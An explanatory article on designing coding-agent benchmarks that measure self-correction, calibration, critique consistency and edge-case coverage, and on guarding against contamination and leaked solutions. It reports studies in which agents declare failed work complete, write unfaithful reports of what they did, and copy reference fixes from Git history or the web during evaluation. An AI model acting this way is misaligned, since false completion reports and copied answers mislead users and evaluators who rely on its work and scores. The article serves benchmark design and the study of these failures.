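# Designing benchmarks for self-correction and calibration in AI coding agents

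## What a coding-agent benchmark is made of, and what a pass rate leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project until it declares a task done. A benchmark for coding agents is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method, so people can compare agents and follow progress from year to year. Most of these benchmarks report a single number, the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes every test in a set hidden from the agent.

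A pass rate measures how often an agent succeeds, but not whether the agent can tell when it has failed, which can matter just as much to someone about to merge its code. Researchers have therefore started to also measure whether an agent repairs its own mistakes, whether its stated confidence is reliable, whether its code reviews are consistent, and whether its tests cover the unusual inputs where bugs tend to occur. All of these measurements build on the same setup as the pass rate.

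### The parts of a repository task

Benchmark builders usually start from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. They take a snapshot of the code from just before the project's developers fixed a bug or added a feature, and pair it with a request in ordinary language, typically the bug report that prompted the fix. They put the snapshot in a container, a sealed software environment that holds the right version of every library the project needs and behaves the same way on any machine.

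The agent works inside the container through a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools. A language model only produces text. When that text contains a command, such as one to open a file or run a script, the harness executes it and feeds the output back to the model, which then writes its next step. This repeats until the agent declares the task done or exhausts its budget. The harness then collects and hands over the patch, the set of code changes the agent made.

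A grader, the general term for whatever assigns the score, applies the patch to the snapshot and runs the hidden tests. (Anthropic also uses this term, and calls a single attempt at a task a trial and the full record of that attempt a transcript.) There are two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the bug is fixed, so they show whether the patch did what was requested. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and they catch a patch that repairs one thing but breaks another. Benchmark builders sort the tests by running them with and without the reference solution, which is usually the patch that the project's own developers wrote. Many papers call this solution the gold patch.

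In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) write R for the snapshot, X\* for the reference solution, and R ∘ X for the code with patch X applied. A fail-to-pass test fails on R and passes on R ∘ X\*, while a pass-to-pass test passes on both. The agent's own patch X̂ solves the task exactly when all the tests pass on R ∘ X̂. This condition doesn't require X̂ to resemble X\*, and it doesn't cover how the agent got there or what it reported at the end.

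The design goes back to Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before merging) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The average task pairs a 195-word report with a codebase of 438,000 lines, of which the reference solution edits about 33. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

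Part of SWE-bench's difficulty came from flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, three developers to a task, for vague requests and for tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, with a new container-based evaluation harness. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The software around the model also had a large effect on scores. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks in an early setup and 28.3% in a later one. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure in the field until OpenAI stopped using it because of faulty tests and memorised solutions, as described in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

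### One bug report from request to verdict

The entire request in task django-11099 of SWE-bench Verified is a bug report by Grosse, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks new usernames against a pattern, which at the time was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The square brackets list the permitted characters, `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks its end. In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline (a line break) at the end of the text, so the pattern wrongly accepts "joe" followed by a newline. Grosse proposed using the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z` instead.

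The reference solution, which OpenAI reprints, changes one line in the validator for plain ASCII names and one in the validator for Unicode names. It replaces `$` with `\Z` and leaves `^` alone because `^` already rejects a newline at the start of a name. According to the comments under Grosse's report, the developer checked this after a reviewer remarked that the tests did not cover it.

Tests for a bug like this are short. *test_validators.py*, from a later copy of Django's tests shipped by the Linux distribution Debian, lists names that the ASCII validator must accept, such as "jean-marc", and names that it must reject, such as "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. On the snapshot, the test fails because the old pattern accepts the name with the newline. With the fix, the test passes. A patch that rejected every username would also reject that name, but it would fail the same test because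 it rejected "jean-marc". The file also contains tests of password rules, which are unrelated to the bug, and tests like these serve as pass-to-pass tests.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises the transcripts of two agents on this task. Both agents found the two validators and made the edit Grosse had suggested, with `\A` at the front and `\Z` at the end. This edit differs from the reference solution by one marker but behaves identically, so both patches should pass. The first agent wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django settings, then a third that tested the new pattern in isolation. After seeing the pattern reject a trailing newline, it submitted without running Django's own tests and left all three scripts in the project. The second agent confirmed that the old pattern accepted the bad name, made the edit, ran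 494 tests from Django's authentication suite, and left no stray files. A pass rate would credit each agent with one solved task, even though a user has better grounds for trusting the second agent's run.

### Two agents that both solve 60 of 100

A pass rate leaves out more when agents fail. Suppose agents X and Y each solve 60 of the same 100 tasks. Y reports all 100 as done. X warns about 38 of its patches, and 34 of those fail.

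| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, reported as done | 56 | 60 |
| Passed, with a needless warning | 4 | 0 |
| Failed, with a warning | 34 | 0 |
| Failed, reported as done | 6 | 40 |
| **Pass rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Share correct among patches reported as done | 56 of 62 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Someone who merges everything Y reports as done will merge 40 silent misses, which are patches submitted as complete that fail the hidden tests. With X, the number is six. In exchange, a person has to review the 38 patches X flagged, four of which were fine. The warnings justify that extra work only because most of them fall on failures. An agent that flagged every patch would have no silent misses, but its warnings wouldn't help anyone tell which patches fail.

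Real agents often behave as Y does. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine leading models chains of 5 to 15 programming jobs, each job building on the agent's own earlier code. Agents that failed a job often checked the work only against their own idea of what it should do, then stopped early and reported success.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) examines the same gap by counting submissions. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run and solved 44% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted on 70% and solved 50%. GPT-5 submitted five failing patches on 19 of the 50 tasks, and Gemini did so on four. On every task where Gemini never submitted, its transcripts showed the same few commands repeating in a loop, and most of those tasks reached the step limit. Getting stuck does warn the user, but it's weak evidence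 that the agent had judged its own work inadequate. Mehta calls Gemini's failures honest because an agent that submits nothing at least misleads nobody, but that description is probably too generous.

### Four qualities to measure separately

Self-correction is finding and repairing an error in work already done, with or without outside feedback. X flagged 34 of its failures but repaired none of them. The final pass rate can't isolate this ability, because revision can break working code as well as fix errors. If an agent starts with 60 passing patches out of 100, then makes ten successful corrections (wrong work becomes right) and ten false reversals (right work becomes wrong), it still scores 60. To measure self-correction, a benchmark has to compare the work before and after revision.

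The limited evidence suggests that agents are weak at noticing earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, found that agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Gloaguen and colleagues studied the opposite risk, that agents change code that is already correct. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference solution in advance, and gave agents the old bug reports, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents edited it anyway in 35 to 65% of cases. A needless edit doesn't always break something, but each one could cause a false reversal, and a benchmark in which every task requires a change can't show how often agents make needless edits to correct code.

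Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities of success and observed success rates. Suppose X had written "90%" on each patch it sent without a warning and "10%" on each patch it flagged. Of the 62 patches without a warning, 56 passed (90%), and of the 38 flagged patches, four passed (11%). X would be almost perfectly calibrated but would still have repaired nothing. Y could also be well calibrated by writing "60%" on all 100 patches, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to reread. Y would lack discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. A good score for stated confidence has to reward both calibration and discrimination.

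A critique is a reviewer's verdict on a piece of work together with the reasons for it, which a probability doesn't include. The reviewer may be the same agent that did the work. Critique consistency is the degree to which critiques stay the same when nothing relevant changes, and fit the revision that follows. Suppose an agent reviews the username patch twice, with the changed files in a different order the second time, and approves it once and rejects it once. The code is the same in both reviews, so it can't explain the difference. Or suppose the agent objects that the patch misses the trailing newline, and then rewrites an error message. The critique may have been right, but it did not guide the repair.

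An agent can be consistent without being right. Anthropic engineers report that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre, and a reviewer that praises everything is perfectly consistent. In Mehta's repeated runs, when a model failed a task all five times, its wrong patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks do, which suggests that the model misread the request the same way each time.

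Edge-case coverage is the share of unusual but valid inputs and conditions that a test suite checks. Unlike the other three qualities, which describe how an agent handles its own or others' work, it describes tests, both the benchmark's hidden tests and those an agent writes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch to the algebra library SymPy that passed the benchmark's hidden tests but was wrong. When given a complex coordinate, the patched code didn't correctly raise an error, as the reference solution does. Gaps like this affect more than the pass rate, because a benchmark also uses the hidden tests to decide whether a revision fixed anything and whether a confident agent was right. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned from the start that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code.

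An agent's overconfident report often rests on thin tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task that required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But its code skipped the indexes on any table whose key was already composite (made of several columns), and the tests didn't show what happened to those tables. Even when an agent's own tests pass, that can be weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc*, the hidden fail-to-pass tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agents' final tests of their own work had passed, and 47.9% of the time when those tests had failed.

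Good coverage doesn't help an agent that never runs its tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 handled a request to make a Django database lookup reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a guard that raises an error if the value is not in the pair (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the guard accepts 1. The agent had written a test that used the number 1, but its attempts to run that test failed because of a problem with the environment, and the test runner collected no tests. The agent ended the run anyway, and the hidden test failed. A working test run would have shown the agent an error to correct. Even without one, the agent could have alerted the user that the fix was unchecked by stating low confidence.

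## Choosing tasks that models have not seen

The fix for the Django username bug is public, both in Django's repository and in SWE-bench. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier, the model reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the edit. Researchers use the term "contamination" for this kind of exposure during training. It inflates the pass rate and can distort other measurements even more. An agent that remembers the reference solution writes correct code on its first attempt, so it has no error of its own to repair. Its high confidence is justified on that task, but is little evidence of how well it would judge its work on a new project.

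Designers have four main sources of tasks that models are less likely to have seen. One relies on a model's training cutoff, the date of the newest data it learned from.

| Source of tasks | Why models may not have seen them | Main cost | How the protection wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public projects under copyleft licences | Companies may avoid training on the code for legal reasons | Fewer projects to choose from | The code stays downloadable, and copies of the tasks spread |
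| Private company code | The code isn't on the public internet | Buying or licensing code that outsiders can't inspect | Each test run shows code to the company that runs the model |
| Tasks collected after training cutoffs | The fix didn't exist when training data was gathered | Constant collection, with little human checking | Newer models have later cutoffs |
| New tasks written for real repositories | No solution exists until someone writes one | Many hours of engineers' time | Tasks leak, or the designer publishes them |

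### How SWE-bench Pro used licences and private code

SWE-bench Pro combines copyleft projects with private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They divided the tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and anyone can download it.
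- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps it private as a future check on whether models have been tuned to the public tasks.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 startup codebases. Scale bought some of these, and others came from companies it had acquired or its employees had founded. It publishes scores on this set but not the code.

All the open-source repositories in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and modify the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Permissive licences, such as MIT, don't require this, so permissively licensed code is an obvious choice for training data. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI, who created the benchmark, thought it "highly likely" that companies would keep copyleft code out of commercial training sets to avoid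 legal trouble.

This is a prediction about how companies will behave, and nothing technical enforces it. Five months after SWE-bench Pro's release, OpenAI probed several models for memorised answers and found some contamination. The cases were rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution. The licences may have helped, but the benchmark was also new, and its long solutions are much harder to recite in full than a one-line fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies later began to footnote their own scores. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro result when it launched the model in April 2026, and Anthropic attached a similar warning to Claude Opus 4.7.

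Designers who publish tasks can slow this process. OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find the files and filter them out of their training data. Canary strings work only if developers do this filtering.

Testing agents on private code exposes it to the companies being tested, even if it never appears online, because an agent sends the files it reads to the company that runs its model. Deng and colleagues did all their detailed analysis on the public set to avoid leaking the commercial one.

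### Longer tasks and rewritten descriptions

Deng and colleagues also wanted harder tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro excludes trivial edits, and its average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. No repository contributes more than 100 tasks, so an agent can't get a high score by being unusually good at one project.

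To find tasks, the team searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) in which the later commit fixed a bug or added a feature and included fail-to-pass tests. This method doesn't depend on a well-written bug report, but it often leaves the agent with no usable request. For one task, the original text was just "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A person expanded it into a full report, explaining that the application imports versions 2.1 and 3.0 of the contact format but rejects 4.0, giving steps to reproduce the failure, and describing the expected behaviour.

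Each description also has a list of requirements and, where the tests call new functions or classes, an interface that gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a backup source of book data for Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue. The interface for this task lists functions such as `stage_from_google_books`. Without the interface, an agent could write a correct function under another name and fail the hidden tests.

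The added detail makes the tasks less realistic. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it may make them too prescriptive, since developers often have to work out what a vague request means. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with shorter, more natural requests, uses the Open Library task as an example of over-specification. The task's description is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 code symbols. The detail also makes edge-case coverage harder to measure. For example, the agent is instructed to log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns more than one result for a single ISBN, so an agent that handles this case correctly may simply have followed instructions.

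### The first scores, and the gap on private code

In September 2025, the best agents scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but none reached 25% on SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues ran five models on its public and commercial sets, all in the same harness.

| Model | Public set (731 tasks) | Commercial set (276 tasks) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
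| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The low scores were partly a result of tight limits on each run. Scale AI later disclosed that it had capped the runs at $2 and 50 turns per task. It then repeated the public tasks with no cost cap and up to 250 turns, and reported the results on its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, overtaking GPT-5 at 36.3%.

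Every model did worse on the commercial set. In its announcement, Scale treats this drop as evidence that models are less able to solve problems in code they haven't seen. In their paper, Deng and colleagues put more weight on the complexity of business software. Both explanations fit the scores, because the commercial code is private and may also be harder.

Other differences could also contribute. On the public set, every model failed more than 90% of the time on some repositories, while certain models solved over half the tasks in other repositories. Models also tended to do better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript. With only 18 startups in the commercial set, an unlucky selection of projects or languages could lower the average without any memorisation. Chance in which tasks were sampled also matters. If we treat the tasks as independent samples, the 95% interval for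 Claude Opus 4.1's drop runs from about zero to ten points. GPT-5's drop is too large for that kind of chance alone to explain, but its cause is still unclear.

The held-out set could narrow down the explanations. Its tasks come from the same kind of open-source project as the public ones, but Scale hasn't released them. If a model did much better on the public set than on the held-out set, exposure to the published tasks would be a likely reason. If it scored about the same on both and worse only on the commercial set, then either private code is harder or models benefit from training on open-source code in general. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Scale Labs keeps the held-out results off its public leaderboards.

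Following the gap over time would also help. The difficulty of a fixed set of tasks doesn't change, so if newer models improved much more on the public set than on the commercial one, exposure would become a more plausible explanation. A plain-language summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for ICML 2026 reports that the best models score below 45% on the public tasks and below 20% on the proprietary ones. That gap looks wider than in the original results, but the comparison is only meaningful if both sets had the same run limits, because longer runs alone had already raised Claude Sonnet 4 to 42.7% on the public set.

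### Collecting new tasks continuously

A benchmark can keep collecting new tasks instead of hiding old code, because a model can't have memorised a fix that developers wrote after its training cutoff. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several benchmarks that work this way, including LiveSWEBench, SWE-MERA and SWE-bench-Live. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes RepoLaunch, the agent that SWE-bench-Live uses to build the containers and check the tasks without human help.

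The cloud company Nebius runs *SWE-rebench*. To build it, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 mainly Python repositories. They chose projects with permissive licences, which make the code easier to reuse. SWE-bench Pro made the opposite choice, but SWE-rebench relies on the dates of tasks to avoid those that models have seen. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a single issue, changed between 1 and 15 files, and changed both tests and other code. This left about 153,400 candidates.

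The next step was to get each project running, which SWE-bench's builders had done by hand. A language model read files such as the installation guide and wrote up to three sets of setup instructions. If an installation or test run failed, the model read the error log and revised the instructions. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline then checked each task's tests the way SWE-bench does, which left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

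Nobody could check that many tasks by hand, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified. It labels each task for difficulty, clarity of the request, and fairness of the tests. On 413 validation examples, its accuracy was 81% for difficulty, 79% for clarity and 67% for the tests. The clarity score is unimpressive because 329 of the 413 examples had the same clarity label, so always choosing that label would have been right 80% of the time. The labels can help users filter a large collection, but they're a poor substitute for reading the task.

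For the benchmark, the team selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories. They ran every model five times in the same simple harness and reported the average pass rate and the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5). They also flagged results that included tasks older than the model's release. This rule is cautious because a model's training cutoff usually falls some time before its release.

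Models scored lower on SWE-rebench tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3-0324, for example, solved 39.7% of Verified and 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, but Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that automatically collected tasks are also more likely to be unclear or unsolvable.

Comparing two periods within SWE-rebench avoids much of this problem because the same pipeline produced both sets of tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 31.1% on tasks from January and 26.7% on tasks from March and April. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3, which came out before either period, rose from 19.1% to 21.9%. It can't have memorised either set, so its rise suggests that the later tasks were not harder overall. GPT-4.1's drop may therefore reflect contamination, though a four-point fall in one model is weak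 evidence. Any refreshed benchmark can check for changes in difficulty by running the same old model on every new batch.

### What continuous collection looks like in 2026

The February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026) had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and ten models scored 60% or more. Each task is worth about 1.8 points, so the gap between the best and worst of those ten is about three tasks.

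Scores from different periods are also hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@5 of 55.1% in the September 2025 update and 69.6% on the February 2026 tasks. The model was the same, but the tasks and rules had changed. The team had removed an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, begun to provide the names of functions that the tests call, much as SWE-bench Pro does. They also stop running most older models after a while, which makes it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects better models or easier conditions.

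According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update added 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, and replaced the small monthly updates with larger batches. Larger batches give steadier scores, but their oldest tasks have been public for longer by the time anyone uses them.

Old tasks eventually become available for training. In June, Andriushchenko (*SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026) released 860 old tasks, sorted by month, with ready-made containers. Nebius also uses the approach to produce training data directly. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor pipeline that turned project histories into more than 32,000 runnable tasks in 20 languages for training agents. Anyone who builds a benchmark from pull requests has to assume that developers are collecting the same ones for the next generation of models. A score on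 fresh tasks is informative for a model whose training cutoff came before them, but a later model needs a new batch.

### Writing new tasks for real repositories

Engineers can also invent a bug report or feature request for an existing project, then write the solution and tests themselves. The surrounding code may be familiar to a model, but there is no earlier solution to memorise. Engineers can also build the task around a particular edge case or a mistake that agents tend to make, whereas a task from the project's history tests whatever its developers happened to fix.

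Writing tasks privately is expensive. OpenAI calls it "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary", and points to GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. For a coding task, someone has to write a realistic request, a working solution and tests that accept other valid solutions, and ideally someone else checks all three.

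Invented tasks may also differ from developers' actual work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) makes this argument and presents a benchmark built on private code licensed from real companies. In one task, the agent must repair a billing service so that it charges each business the right tax and exempt customers none. The best of eight agents succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, with eight runs of each per agent, so one task that suits a particular model can raise its score by ten points. Even with licensed code, producing enough realistic tasks for a precise score is still expensive.

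### Secrecy against outside checking

Secrecy helps keep tasks out of training data, but it also prevents users from finding mistakes in them. Outside researchers were able to find problems in SWE-bench Pro because it has a public set. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran models on all 731 public tasks in a uniform setup, and found and fixed several problems in the evaluation software. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

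Outsiders can't audit the commercial set in the same way. If it contained more faulty tasks than the public set, that alone could produce the gap in the September 2025 scores, and only Scale could check.

Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to assess. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI didn't disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and it gave no scores for other companies' models. Readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 would also show an improvement on anyone else's tasks.

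Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Benchmark owners would publish how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how they checked for leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to internal benchmarks. An audit trail would help readers judge a sealed set, but they would still have to trust the owner's account of it.

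Designers can reduce the need for trust by letting an independent reviewer inspect the sealed tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing the tasks after retiring them. They can also release the agent's stated confidence and final result for every sealed task without revealing any code. Outsiders could then recalculate the calibration score, but they would still need the tests to check whether each pass or failure was correct.

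## Testing for memorised answers and leaked solutions

Even well-chosen tasks need checking, because an agent can get the answer without working it out. The model may have memorised it during training (contamination), or the agent may find it during the test, for example in the project's history or on the web (a solution leak). Designers can look for contamination before running any agents, by questioning the models and by comparing familiar code with unfamiliar code. To deal with leaks, they have to seal the container and then read the run logs.

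### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", information that is in Django's release notes but not in the task.

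OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and hidden tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model remembered. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the model's reply.
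3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific detail had come back, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used what it had learned to adjust its next question.
4. For each "strong" result, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI staff also read the examples that it published.

The last step is necessary because GPT-5 had the answers and could hint at them. In one example, the task is to stop Django from querying its database when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5 supplied the task's identifier and part of its title, and GPT-5.2 produced the line `if username is None or password is None`, which matches the reference solution exactly. The hint mentions the username but doesn't suggest checking the password, so GPT-5.2 had probably memorised the line.

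However, GPT-5.2 put the line in the wrong place. The reference solution first looks for the username under whatever field name the site uses, and stops only if that fails. GPT-5.2's version stops before checking that field, so it could reject valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address. An agent that relied on this memory could fail the task.

In an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method, then quoted word for word a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The reference solution deletes those lines, so they were already in the snapshot, where any agent working on the task could read them. The quotation shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but it's weaker evidence that Claude had memorised the fix.

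OpenAI used the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, whose copyleft projects were meant to be less familiar to models, and got the milder results described earlier. It published examples and a general comparison but no rates, so readers can't tell how much milder the results were. Anyone repeating the procedure should publish the share of tasks with strong recall for each model. Including some tasks written after the models' training cutoffs would also help, because any "strong" results on those would show how often the questioner's hints and good guesses can be mistaken for memory.

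### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar code

A probe can show that a model remembers something, but not whether the memory raised its score. Designers can test this, as on SWE-rebench, by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff and using an older model to check whether the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

Designers can also sort tasks by how closely they resemble training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Models' performance on the exercises most and least similar to the training data differed by 32 to 62.5%. Memorisation may not explain all of this difference, because exercises that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier.

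*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) compares benchmark code with other code from the same projects. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta couldn't compare requests from before and after a training cutoff, because only one of the 4,404 distinct requests was newer than the earliest cutoff they considered.

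Instead, they took blocks of changed lines from the reference solutions, gave each model the first 40% of a block, and asked it to write the rest. They counted a continuation as nearly verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9 out of 1. They repeated the test on other code that the same projects had added before the model's training cutoff, and on code added afterwards. A model can't have memorised the later code, so its success there shows how often it can guess what comes next.

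| Model | Benchmark blocks reproduced | Older code from the same projects reproduced | Chain completion on memorised projects minus other projects, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | −4.6 (−17.6 to +7.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | −7.2 (−24.4 to +10.5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +8.9 (−4.6 to +21.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +10.6 (−7.3 to +28.4) |

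The GPT, GLM and Kimi models on the leaderboard reproduced less than 2% of the benchmark blocks, about the same as for code written after their training cutoffs. Three Claude models reproduced far more, but none reproduced benchmark blocks at a clearly higher rate than older code from the same projects. They seem to have memorised parts of the projects in general, and the test showed no sign of extra exposure to the benchmark's solutions.

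The last column shows whether this memory helped. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta compared the projects it had partly memorised with the rest and found no measurable difference in how many chains it completed. But the intervals are wide. The one for Claude Opus 5 runs from a small disadvantage to an advantage of more than 20 points, so the comparison can't rule out a real benefit.

### Why recall and scores can come apart

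A model that can recite a solution doesn't necessarily use it. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly in the probe, but when it worked on the corresponding requests as an agent, its patches contained an average of only 20% of those lines. In a chain, each request builds on the agent's own earlier code, so the developers' original lines may no longer fit. A model may also remember the solution to a task it could have solved anyway, so remembering it doesn't raise the model's score.

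Recall inflates a score most clearly when the tests require something that the task description leaves out. An agent might guess an unstated parameter name such as `edit_only`, but it can't deduce it from the description. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it because training had given them these missing details. Tasks like this are a good place to start looking for contamination, and designers should repair them even if they find none.

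Failing to recite a solution doesn't show that a model has no memory of it either. Claude Opus 5 refused to reproduce source text in a third of Cuadron and Gupta's requests, and two GLM models sometimes hit their output limit before answering. A different question might also have led a model to recite more. And a model can remember which file to edit, or what approach the developers took, without being able to recite their code. That knowledge can be enough to solve a task, but a test for nearly verbatim matches would not detect it.

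For these reasons, a probe is better used to mark suspicious tasks than to certify that a benchmark is clean. Designers can then publish each result, including those for calibration and self-correction, with and without the marked tasks.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Most projects record their history with Git, in a hidden folder named `.git`. Unless designers clean this folder when they take the snapshot, it still contains later versions of the code, including the reference solution.

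SWE-bench Pro's containers included Git history that contained the answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the answer in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. They used ordinary commands such as `git log --all`, which lists commits from every branch, and `git show`, which shows a commit's changes. Most other models ignored the history.

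The web can be an even bigger source of leaks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. A model read the logs of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost verbatim. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history. Altogether, 63% of the successful runs retrieved the answer.

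Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point. Cursor has an interest in criticising public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study.

Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than the amount of copying might suggest. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose answers it retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32%, so it could evidently solve many of them without help. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Looking up a fix doesn't show whether an agent could have solved the task without it.

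Leaks can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points when the answers were accessible, but lost by more than four points in the sealed environment.

The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped its SWE-bench Pro tasks from its coding index in June 2026 and added DeepSWE. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* doesn't give a reason, so it's unclear whether copied solutions prompted the change.

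### Sealing the environment

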